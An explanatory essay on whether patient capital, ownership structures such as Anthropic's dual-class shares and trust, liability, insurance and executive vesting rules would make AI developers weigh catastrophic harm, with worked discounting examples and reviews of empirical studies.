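# Patient capital and long-term incentives for AI developers

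## What patient capital means and who owns AI developers now

Patient capital is money from investors who are able and willing to hold an investment through years of low or no returns. The idea is old in finance, but some people now apply it to AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, because they suspect these companies give too little weight to harms that are years away. They propose changing who owns the companies and how executives are paid. They reason that an executive who cannot sell her shares until 2035 has a motive in 2026 to worry about what might go wrong by then.

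All such proposals raise two questions. The first is whether the change would lengthen the company's time horizon. The second is whether a company with a longer horizon would consider catastrophic harm in its decisions or only plan its profits further ahead. Most of the evidence comes from banks, mines, airlines and other ordinary businesses, so it also matters how closely AI developers resemble them. AI developers differ at least in their ownership, which is rather unusual.

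### Horizons and discounting

A decision-maker's time horizon is how far into the future they give real weight to costs and benefits. It seldom ends on a particular date. Later sums count for less and less, and discounting measures how much less. At a yearly discount rate r, a payment of C dollars due in t years is worth C / (1 + r)^t today. For example, $100 due in ten years is worth about $61 today at 5%, and about $25 at 15%. The rate reflects what the money could earn elsewhere in the meantime, plus a margin for the chance that the payment never arrives.

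Suppose a project costs $40 now and pays $100 in ten years. Investors who want 5% a year should take it, because at that rate the $100 is worth about $61 today. Investors who want 15% should turn it down, because to them it is worth only about $25. Neither group has made a mistake. Short-termism, by contrast, means giving up a larger long-run gain for a smaller early one because of pressure or incentives. A manager would be acting this way if the owners were content with 5% but the manager refused the project to protect this quarter's profit.

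Discounting shrinks future losses in the same way as future gains. At a 15% annual rate, a $100 loss ten years away counts as about $25 in a decision made today, while the same loss three years away counts as about $66. Anyone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years therefore cannot blame a company's neglect of the danger mainly on a high discount rate.

People who call for "long-term" owners tend to conflate holding a share for a long time, valuing distant profit, and caring about harm to outsiders. An investor can do any one of these without the others. An index fund keeps a company for as long as it stays in the index, which may be decades, without any opinion about the company's profits in 2040. A trader who sells after a week may have paid a price that only makes sense if profits in 2040 are enormous, because the next buyer is paying for those profits too. A family that has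 owned a factory for three generations, and plans for a fourth, can still let it pollute the river if the people downstream bear the cost. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality.

### Are companies short-sighted at all?

The best-known evidence that companies put short-term earnings ahead of long-term value is a survey of finance chiefs. For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2004) surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed another 20 in depth. They found that companies will sacrifice economic value to meet an earnings target because the market punishes a miss so severely. About 78% of the executives would give up value for smooth earnings, and 55% would avoid starting a very profitable project if it meant missing the target. According to a press account, *Survey Finds Profit Pressure Is Leading to Poor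 Decisions*, about 80% would cut research, advertising or maintenance if the cut would do no immediate damage but could do some later.

When Graham and colleagues published the study in a journal in 2005, they stressed the stranger finding that managers would rather take real actions with bad long-run consequences than adjust reported earnings within accounting rules. The timing may explain part of this, because the executives answered in late 2003, two years after Enron collapsed, when creative accounting could end a career in a way that postponing a factory could not.

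These numbers are large, but they don't measure how much long-run value companies lose. The 55% includes both executives who would delay a project by a month and those who would cancel it.

Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, and Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, doubt that the loss is large. Kaplan notes that critics have made this complaint for decades. If American companies had been underinvesting in their futures all that time, he argues, their profits should have fallen by now, and they have not. Roe points out that research spending in the American economy has risen, and that the stock market has given some of its highest valuations to technology companies whose big profits were still far off.

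AI developers fit the doubters' case closely. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, much of it from a one-off charge (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors still valued it at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, a price that depends on earnings in later years.

The survey and the doubters can both be right, since managers may cut back good projects at the end of a quarter while the market as a whole invests heavily in projects with distant payoffs. But Kaplan and Roe are writing about companies' own profits, and investors can value AI profits fifteen years out without placing any value on the people the technology might hurt. Patient investors may well fund the building of riskier systems sooner, contrary to the hope that their money will slow development.

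### Anthropic's shares and votes

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its shares sold at $83, closed the day at $97.17, and fell to about $88 the next morning, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Falls Over 9% Day After Record IPO*. The public offering raised about $93.5 billion, a record for an IPO, and a group of technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares directly.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for the sale, lists five classes of common stock, of which the public could buy only Class A.

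| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors; the co-founders also own some | One per share, but 49.9% in total on general matters | Full |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | None |
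| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board; no vote on general matters | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

Anthropic's seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, according to a Reuters calculation in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Their Class F share gives them a majority of the general vote, which new share issues do not dilute. Each co-founder has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they cannot form a majority, the share follows the split among Class A holders. The co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, calculates that a co-founder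 could give away 98% and keep a say.

Anthropic's board has seven seats, of which the trust fills four and the holders of Class F and Class A shares fill three, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. One of the five trustee seats was empty in late October. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

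Anthropic warns buyers that this may lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". A company that merely had a long horizon would not need to warn of conflict with its long-term financial interests, because it would be pursuing them. The trust and the legal form are supposed to add concern for outsiders. Anthropic cites its refusal to build image and video generators, which would have sold well, as proof of intent. It has also restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. It made both choices while it was still private, and it has been listed for only a few weeks.

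The founders' control can end under set conditions, but so far the trust's has no such provision. If fewer than three of the seven founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days, a transition begins, and after 450 days the company takes back the Class F share without payment, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. The board then splits into three groups that serve staggered three-year terms, as a Reuters report on KSL explains, so a single year's election would reach only about a third of the seats. Large American companies have mostly dropped that arrangement because it makes directors slower to answer to shareholders. The delay appeals to a company that wants to resist impatient shareholders, but it would equally slow shareholders who wanted more caution.

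Anthropic still needs money. It has committed to nearly $900 billion of computing, Khaleej Times reports, and some of that depends on financing it does not control. Investors who cannot outvote the founders can still refuse to buy the next batch of shares or bonds, or demand better terms. "They've got to get to profitability soon", said Bill Gunderson, a fund manager, on the day of the listing. One analytics firm estimates that index-tracking funds may hold up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, and those funds will keep them regardless of worries about profitability. They do so automatically, though, without making any judgement about safety.

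### The other large developers

Founders control most of Anthropic's publicly traded rivals. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's company xAI and its Grok models, went public in June. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk’s interplanetary manifesto* reported from the May filing that Musk would control 85% of the votes through special shares and would receive another billion shares if SpaceX puts a million people in a colony on Mars. That award has a very long horizon, but it does not depend on whether Grok is safe. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent, and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta, through shares that carry ten votes each.

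Founders often defend such shares as protection from impatient investors. Lichtenberg cites figures collected by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of American companies going public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies with more than one class beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that founder control improves long-run management, because three years is a short period and the founders of the most promising companies are the ones who can insist on keeping the votes.

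Meta is a harder case for the view that founders with secure control will look after outsiders. In August it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, The Straits Times notes, after years of pushing back against shareholders who had tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. Those shareholders could not outvote Zuckerberg, so he was free to ignore their warnings. Given the size of the payment, that could be called a failure of foresight as much as of concern.

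OpenAI is still private, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints its directors. The company filed confidentially for a listing in June and expects to go ahead in 2027, and the prospect is already changing how it plans. On 3 December its president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" had replaced measures such as weekly users as the company's main metric, because a public company will face "increasing scrutiny on our business metrics". He also told them to plan around six months rather than two years, because "two years is an eternity ..." (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO*).

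The planned listing seems to have shortened OpenAI's horizon before any shares have traded, though it may not be the only cause. Ordinary discounting would not justify a six-month limit on planning, since at a 15% discount rate, $100 of revenue two years away is still worth about $76 today. Brockman justified the shorter plan by the speed of the field. OpenAI was also short of money. Its revenue had stalled nearly 20% below target, it expected to burn $45 billion during 2026, and it was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round. Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* reports that the memo kept long-term bets such as drug development and told staff to resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission". Still, Brockman tied the new measure to the listing, and staff now have a reason to put off work that brings in revenue late or never, including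 much safety work.

Some of the mechanisms that might encourage longer-term decisions change pay and liability within the company. These are later vesting and longer holding periods for executives' shares, clawbacks of pay after harm comes to light, debt-like pay, personal liability, and bonuses tied to safety. The others involve ownership and investment. They are long-term shareholders such as sovereign wealth funds, ownership by foundations, investment by cloud and chip companies, different contracts for fund managers, extra votes for long-held shares, a stock exchange for long-term companies, and pressure from shareholders through votes and talks with management.

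## Why a longer time horizon does not make a company bear the harm it causes

Someone who buys $1,000 of Anthropic shares can lose at most $1,000. If one of the company's models wrecks a city's power grid, the people of the city can sue Anthropic and take its cash, computers and other assets, but they can't take the shareholder's house. Nearly every large company has this protection, called limited liability, because few people would invest in a business they have no time to supervise if they could be made to pay its debts. It also limits the owners' losses to the value of their shares, however much harm the company causes.

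The argument against relying on patient owners is that owners can lose at most their stake. A catastrophe could do far more damage than the whole company is worth, and most of that damage would fall on people who own little or none of the company. A patient owner cares more than an impatient one about losing her stake in ten years, but her patience does not make her give any more weight to other people's losses.

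The argument is short in symbols too. Suppose a safety measure lowers the probability of a disaster by Δp. The disaster would do H dollars of harm in t years, when the company would otherwise be worth V. At a yearly discount rate r, the measure is worth

Δp × min(H, V) / (1 + r)^t

to the owners, where min(H, V) means whichever of the two is smaller. To everyone taken together it is worth

Δp × H / (1 + r)^t.

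When the harm exceeds the company's value, the second figure is H/V times the first at any discount rate. Lowering the rate increases both figures by the same proportion.

### The judgment-proof problem

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed a general version of this problem in the 1980s. A person or company is judgment-proof when it has too few assets to pay for the harm it could cause. Even if a court orders it to pay in full, the victims won't get the full amount. Since the company knows this in advance, it spends less on precautions than it would if it expected to pay for all the harm.

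Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, applies the point to AI in an essay for Noema. He imagines a system that kills a million people. Compensation for those deaths would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, and past that point the company has no financial reason to prevent further harm.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites strong evidence of this problem from studies of environmental damage, including Judson Boomhower's work on oil and gas drillers, which found that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. Trout, who works for an insurer of AI companies, also describes a complication. A company that would go bankrupt after an accident pays for its precautions partly with money that the victims would otherwise have collected, so the precautions cost its owners less than they seem to. In theory, such a company could even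 be too careful. But the owners save this money only if the accident happens, so for a disaster with a 0.5% probability the expected saving is tiny.

Trout doubts that judgment-proofness is the main problem with AI developers' incentives. He concluded that Alphabet and Microsoft could easily survive a $20 billion claim, which he takes to be about the most that commercial insurers could cover, but that several start-ups might not. His figures date from the first half of 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic held about $112 billion in cash, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, so it could now survive such a claim.

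Anthropic could not pay a claim of $20 trillion, however. Even if it could sell itself for $1.75 trillion, its value at the end of its first day of trading, the claimants would get less than nine cents on the dollar. They would actually get even less, because nobody would pay that price for a company that had just caused the disaster.

If the disaster kills everyone, there are no claimants and no courts. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed Anthropic's prospectus on his blog thezvi, writes of the company's shares and bonds that if AI kills everyone, "the stock and the bond perform identically". An investor who was sure of this outcome could not profit by betting on it, because she would not be alive to collect. Share prices are therefore a poor guide to the odds of extinction, and a high price is no evidence that investors think the odds are low. Claims would also be largely impossible to collect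 after a disaster that left survivors but ruined banks and courts.

Extinction would kill the owners too, which gives them a strong reason to prevent it that no share price reflects. But an owner thinking only of herself would ignore the deaths of eight billion other people, and someone with a few hundred shares can't change the odds of extinction. Founders who control a company can, so this personal motive matters more for them than for the investors whom most long-term schemes try to attract.

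### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, a company worth $1 trillion believes that its technology may cause $20 trillion of harm in year ten. A safety measure costing $10 billion today would cut the probability of that harm from 0.5% to 0.1%. If the harm occurs, the company's shares become worthless.

The measure lowers the probability by 0.4 percentage points. The owners avoid an expected loss of $4 billion in year ten (0.4% of $1 trillion), while society avoids one of $80 billion (0.4% of $20 trillion). The present value of both sums depends on the discount rate.

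| Whose losses count | Discount rate | Value of the measure today | Worth $10 billion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The owners' | 15% | About $1 billion | No |
| The owners' | 3% | About $3 billion | No |
| The owners' | 0% | $4 billion | No |
| Society's | 15% | About $20 billion | Yes |
| Society's | 3% | About $60 billion | Yes |

Patient owners value the measure three times as much as impatient owners do, but they still refuse to pay for it, and would refuse even if they did not discount the future at all. The measure would be worthwhile for society even at the impatient owners' higher discount rate.

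The example is fairly generous to the owners. Trout criticizes the usual model of judgment-proof companies partly because it counts only a company's current assets and ignores the profits it would lose if it failed. The example's market value of $1 trillion already includes the profits that investors expect.

If the measure had cost $2 billion, patient owners would have paid for it and impatient ones would not. A longer horizon can therefore lead owners to pay for some protection against catastrophe, but only if it is cheap compared with their own stake. Owners of a more valuable company have more to lose, so at 3% they would pay the full $10 billion if the company were worth about $3.4 trillion or more.

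Even if the disaster came in year three, the measure would be worth less than $4 billion to the owners at either rate, so delay does not explain why the price leaves out harm that near.

This argument covers only financial incentives, and a company may choose to spend more on safety than is profitable for its owners. Anthropic's directors could cite its status as a public benefit corporation if they approved something like the $10 billion measure. But they would be acting against the owners' financial interest, and making the owners more patient would not change that.

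### Investors who own a piece of everything

A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies can't so easily push losses onto outsiders, because it owns part of many of them. If it holds shares in a chemical plant and in the fishery downstream, the plant's waste reduces the value of its fishery shares. James Hawley and Andrew Williams, who did much to develop this idea around 2000, called such an investor a universal owner.

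Madison Condon, a law professor at Boston University, has applied the idea to climate change. She argues that diversified investors have a financial motive to make oil companies cut their emissions, even where this lowers those companies' profits, because a hotter world would damage the rest of the investors' portfolios. Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia Law School makes a narrower case in "Systematic Stewardship". He argues that owning many companies already protects an index fund against trouble at any one of them, so its managers can do most for their clients by working on risks that hit the whole market at once, such as climate change or a financial crisis. An AI catastrophe would presumably be a risk of this kind.

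This is the best reply to the argument from limited liability, and it succeeds in the worked example. Suppose 30% of the $20 trillion of harm falls on listed shares. Someone who held the entire market would avoid a $6 trillion loss, so at a 3% discount rate the measure would be worth about $18 billion to her, and she would pay the $10 billion it costs. A fund that owned 1% of every company would also pay, since its share would be $100 million of the cost and about $180 million of the benefit.

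At a 15% discount rate, however, the holder of the whole market values the measure at only about $6 billion and rejects it. Patience changes her decision, but not that of the single company's owners, because she bears much more of the harm. People who want patient capital to improve safety should therefore care at least as much about what else investors own as about how long they hold their shares.

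Even in theory, the reply leaves out the other 70% of the harm, which falls on wages, homes, public services and the lives of people who own no shares. It also doesn't address extinction, since a universal owner couldn't collect returns after that either. Applying it to AI developers raises further difficulties.

Universal owners have few of the votes at Anthropic, Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX, because founders hold the majority. Even if every index fund voted for the $10 billion measure, the founders could defeat it.

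The people who do have the votes are among the least diversified investors anywhere. Anthropic's co-founders held a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). If they owned the same share, about a tenth, of the company in the worked example, they would bear $1 billion of the cost and get back about $300 million. They might well pay anyway, since they have pledged to give away most of their equity and say they founded the company for the sake of safety. But the world would then be relying on their principles rather than on the universal owner's financial motive.

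Investors would also have to know how much the measure reduces the probability of disaster. If it cut the probability from 0.5% to 0.3% instead of 0.1%, it would be worth about $9 billion to the holder of the whole market, and she would turn it down. Nobody can measure the risk of an unprecedented disaster to a fraction of a percentage point. Companies have some private knowledge of how their models behave in tests, but outside investors mostly know what the companies choose or are required to disclose.

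Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that the risk section makes up about 30% of the filing and covers catastrophe, rogue agents and lost jobs. He complains that Anthropic counts these harms only as possible costs to itself. A universal owner needs an account of the costs the company might impose on everyone else. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, proposes that Anthropic publish one as a "Public Risk Statement". He and Oxfam have built a register of 103 AI risks and harms that could be a starting point. It draws on investigations, court cases and technical reports, and it records who bore the costs. Such a statement would be most useful for harms that have already happened, but it could not provide the probability of a harm that has not.

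Diversified investors also profit from AI. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that AI stocks account for nearly three quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026. An index fund owns shares in the developers, the companies that sell them chips, and the companies that hope to replace expensive staff with AI. Its investors would probably welcome a precaution that cost $10 billion and delayed nothing, but they would be much less willing to accept one that slowed the whole industry.

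Suppose, again with invented figures, that AI is about to add $5 trillion to the value of the market and a safety measure would delay that gain by a year. At a 3% discount rate, the delay costs the holder of the whole market about $146 billion. For the measure to be worth that much to her, it would have to cut the probability of the $20 trillion disaster by more than three percentage points. An investor who puts the risk at 0.5% would oppose it, while one who puts it at 10% might support it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong (reported in Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). Universal owners who believed him and already thought the risk was large would have a financial reason to support a slowdown, but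 owning the whole market does not help them judge whether he is right.

### Harms small enough to reach the company

Most of the damage from AI will fall well short of $20 trillion, and a developer may have to pay for much of it. Anthropic's prospectus warns that harmful uses of its models could bring lost customers, lower revenue and financial liabilities, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. Anthropic has already agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors over copyright, which a judge preliminarily approved in 2025, as Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports. Meta's agreement to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety is a larger example of owners eventually paying for harm to users.

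When a company bears a loss itself, a longer time horizon can be enough to change its decision, as supporters of patient capital hope. Suppose a fault will certainly cost a developer $5 billion in lost business in year four unless it spends $3.5 billion on a repair now. Owners who discount at 15% a year value the future loss at about $2.9 billion, so they leave the fault alone. Owners who discount at 3% value it at about $4.4 billion, so they pay for the repair.

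The effect is probably strongest for harm to customers, who can take their business elsewhere. Trout finds in the economic literature that market pressure can partly substitute for liability when a product injures its buyers. People who aren't customers can't apply that pressure. Someone whose hospital loses power because of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model has no subscription to cancel and depends on courts and regulators instead.

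So it matters a great deal whether the precautions that prevent small accidents also prevent enormous ones. Trout expects some overlap, because a company that reduces severe accidents will tend to reduce existential ones too, to the extent that they have the same causes. Better control over what a model can do on a company's network might well help with both. But a developer could also become very good at avoiding the embarrassments that drive customers away, such as offensive answers and leaked data, while its models grew more dangerous in ways no customer had noticed.

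Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. If courts allowed such claims before any catastrophe, the companies would have a reason to care about even the largest risks now.

### Making developers pay for the risk

Several proposals try to change how much of the harm a company bears without changing its time horizon. The simplest is strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which are already subject to strict liability. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he explains that American law mostly requires victims of AI to prove negligence and greatly limits punitive damages, the sums a court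 can add to compensation as a punishment.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues for putting liability at the centre of AI policy. It responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think liability has limited power over frontier AI and see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Strict liability alone would not settle the disagreement in Weil's favour, because it makes victims more likely to win but gives the company no more money to pay them. Lawmakers could also make executives personally liable, but no executive could pay $20 trillion in damages either.

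Compulsory insurance is the standard remedy for companies with too few assets. An insurer charges more for riskier behaviour, so a developer would pay part of the cost of a possible disaster every year through its premiums. Weil's current framework would require more cover as models gain dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard College (2026), which hosted a talk by him in February. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, uses nuclear power as a precedent. He would make developers strictly and exclusively liable, up to a limit, for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, and require them to insure that liability.

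However, ordinary insurance covers far too little to close the gap. In the worked example, the measure would cut the fair price of a $20 billion policy for year ten from $100 million to $20 million, and a company would not spend $10 billion to save $80 million. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, in a passage quoted by National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Anthropic also warns that it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all.

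Uninsured losses threaten the public as well as Anthropic's shareholders, who can lose only their shares. If the harm exceeds what the company and its insurers can pay, victims or taxpayers will bear the rest. Insurers are withdrawing even from much smaller risks. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that by mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states.

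Insurers might still reduce harm through their own safety work. American car insurers pay for a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in a crash, and Trout hopes for something similar in AI. In his 2025 paper, he favours a law that would push the few major developers to insure against catastrophes through a single specialised insurer, ideally one they own together. Other insurers would handle routine claims. Each developer would then have a reason to worry about its rivals' safety. He acknowledges that insurers have a mixed record as private regulators. Some have underpriced risks to win business, and some have helped clients avoid liability through superficial compliance.

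*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government insure the AI risks the market can't, and charge developers a compulsory fee based on the harm they might cause. In the worked example, the safety measure would cut a fee for the whole expected harm from $100 billion to $20 billion in year ten. That $80 billion saving is worth about $20 billion today even at a 15% discount rate, so impatient owners would pay for the measure. To estimate the odds of harm, Trout suggests surveying experts, including the developers, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers even though nobody can check them.

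Weil would address uninsurable harm by punishing near misses. He argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for compensation to be feasible. He therefore wants courts to add punitive damages when a system did limited harm but might have done far more. He explains in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that the aim is for developers to expect to pay damages roughly equal to the harm they expect to cause.

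Suppose the company in the worked example has a 20% chance of a near miss in year ten. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 billion, so a court would have to award $500 billion after a near miss for the company's expected payment to equal the expected harm. If the company had taken the safety measure, the right award would be $100 billion. The prospect of the lower award makes the measure worth about $20 billion today at a 15% discount rate, so impatient owners would again pay for it. But if the chance of a near miss were only 5%, the award without the measure would have to be $2 trillion, twice what the company is worth, and the judgment-proof problem would return.

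Companies might also learn to prevent near misses while leaving the catastrophe as likely as before. Weil concedes this in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes setting the highest damages where preventing the smaller harm would also most reduce the larger risk. A court would then have to judge how the two risks are related, even though the catastrophe has never happened.

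In later work, Trout raises a different doubt about all such schemes. He guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not run OpenAI and xAI much differently if each company had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of a major accident. He thinks the race for market share and founders' overconfidence matter more. This is only a guess, and $80 billion is small compared with the sums in Weil's proposal. Still, a larger penalty will do little to influence a founder who feels certain that his system is safe, because he doesn't expect to pay it.

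In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that liability has gaps. He points out that punitive damages can't do much about a catastrophe that is unlikely to give any warning first, and that a court can't easily hold one developer liable for making its rivals hurry, even if that hurry causes the accident.

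## Long vesting and holding periods for executive shares

Limited liability lets a company's owners avoid paying for part of the harm they do to outsiders. Executives can similarly avoid part of the losses they cause the owners, because they can often sell their shares before anyone knows how their decisions turned out. Suppose an executive approves a risky AI system in 2027 and sells her shares in 2028. If the system causes a disaster in 2030, the people who bought her shares bear the loss. If she had had to keep the shares until 2033, she would have borne it herself.

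Long vesting and holding periods can make an executive care as much as a patient owner does about the share price years from now, but no more than that owner does about harm to outsiders.

### Vesting, holding periods and lock-ups

Executives receive much of their pay as shares, or as options to buy shares at a fixed price. The shares usually vest, or become the executive's own, only after the executive has stayed at the company for some years. The whole grant vests on one date under cliff vesting and in instalments under graded vesting.

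A holding period starts after vesting and stops the owner from selling for a set time. Some companies instead make executives hold shares until they leave, or for a year or two afterwards. A lock-up restricts sales after a company first lists on a stock exchange, and applies to everyone who signs it. *Shares Eligible for Future Sale*, a template from the law firm Cooley, sets the lock-up at 180 days and covers directors, executives and nearly all existing shareholders.

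The table shows how each restriction would affect an executive who receives shares in January 2027 and resigns in June 2028.

| Restriction | Example | After she resigns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vesting | A quarter of the shares vest each January from 2028 to 2031 | She keeps one quarter and loses the rest |
| Holding period | She may sell each batch five years after it vests | She keeps the vested quarter but waits until January 2033 to sell |
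| Holding until after departure | She may sell two years after leaving | She can sell the vested quarter in June 2030 |
| Lock-up | Nobody who signed may sell for 180 days after the listing | She waits for the 180 days to end |

Longer vesting makes quitting expensive. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2015) studied 767 companies that suddenly let all their executives' options vest. The share of chief executives who left voluntarily rose from 6% to 19%. Companies like to keep their executives, but at an AI developer the same incentive to stay would apply to someone who wanted to resign over a dangerous decision. Longer vesting might also make a chief executive more short-sighted, if she props up this year's results to avoid being fired and losing her unvested shares.

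A holding period avoids both problems, because the executive keeps her shares whether she stays or goes. The period should ideally end on a fixed date. If she can sell the shares only once she leaves, she has a reason to leave while the price is high.

### How long pay takes to arrive

Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried, two law professors, are among the critics who argue that executive pay puts too much weight on short-term performance. For a long time nobody could say how short-term it was. Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues (2012), in *The Optimal Duration of Executive Compensation*, proposed a measure called pay duration, which they adapted from the bond market. It is the average time until each part of a year's pay vests, weighted by value:

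Pay duration = (value of each part × years until it vests, added up) / total pay

Salary and bonus count as zero years. Shares that vest in equal yearly instalments over t years take (t + 1)/2 years on average, so a four-year grant takes 2.5. If an executive earns $2 million in cash and $8 million in shares of this kind, her pay duration is

(2 × 0 + 8 × 2.5) / 10 = 2 years.

If she must also hold each batch for five years after it vests, she waits an average of 7.5 years before she can sell the shares, and the figure for the whole package rises to 6 years. Vesting over nine years instead of four, with no holding period, would raise it only to 4 years. Gopalan and colleagues count only the time until vesting, so their measure would give 2 years for the four-year schedule with or without the holding period.

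Researchers calculated that between 2006 and 2009, the average pay duration at large American companies was about 1.44 years for chief executives and 1.22 years for all senior executives. According to Olin Business School's *Establishing an Executive Pay Duration Measure*, the projects these executives oversaw typically took five to ten years to pay off. Pay duration was longer in industries with long projects, such as defence and utilities. It was also fairly long at securities firms, which surprised the researchers after the financial crisis, though they had only ten chief-executive years of data there.

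Companies with shorter pay duration also tended to have higher abnormal accruals, which are accounting entries that count more future earnings in the present than the business seems to justify. The link was stronger at small and young companies, whose accounts are harder for outsiders to check. This is evidence that executives were making current results look better, which doesn't necessarily harm the company's future.

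### What executives do when they can sell

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, tested whether vesting harms investment. They compared investment with the value of the chief executive's shares and options that vested each quarter, using 26,724 quarterly observations from American companies. Boards had mostly set the vesting dates several years earlier, so the dates probably had little to do with whether the company had good projects that quarter.

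When the amount of shares vesting was one standard deviation higher, growth in research and capital spending fell by about 0.2% of the company's assets a year. That is 11% of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million a year at the median company. Chief executives sold more shares in quarters when more vested. Their companies were also more likely to publish optimistic earnings guidance in those quarters, and the executives' sales clustered just after it came out.

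These executives may have been cutting waste rather than good projects. Edmans and colleagues could see how much companies invested but not how well. However, they found no change in other costs, which a general drive for efficiency would be expected to reduce. They also tested whether boards had timed the vesting for periods when good projects would be scarce. The result held when they counted only grants that were at least two years old, and few boards can forecast a bad quarter that far ahead.

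The cuts were small, partly because chief executives had much more to lose later. On average, they held unvested shares and options worth about seven times what vested in a quarter. Someone about to sell $800,000 of shares won't gain much by damaging a company in which she still has $5.7 million.

A 2004 accounting rule, FAS 123-R, removed most of that protection at many companies at once. It made companies report the cost of stock options as an expense, including old options that had not yet vested. Companies could avoid the charge by letting those options vest before the rule applied to them. Ladika and Sautner found in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment* that 723 companies did so. Chief executives' incentives from unvested shares and options fell by 78%.

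The rule created a natural experiment because it took effect at different times for different companies, depending on the month their financial year ended, which has little to do with their investment plans. Ladika and Sautner found that the median company that accelerated its options cut investment by $14 million. Reported earnings and share prices then rose for a while. Over the next year, the chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares they received. Boards are unlikely to have chosen the timing to suit their plans, so this is stronger evidence than the quarterly study that early vesting causes investment cuts. But companies that let everything vest to avoid an accounting charge may already have been run by unusually short-sighted people.

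Flammer and Bansal (2017), in *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, studied the opposite change, an increase in executives' long-term pay. They compared companies where shareholder proposals for such an increase barely passed with companies where they barely failed. A company where 51% voted in favour should be much like one where 49% did, except for the outcome of the vote.

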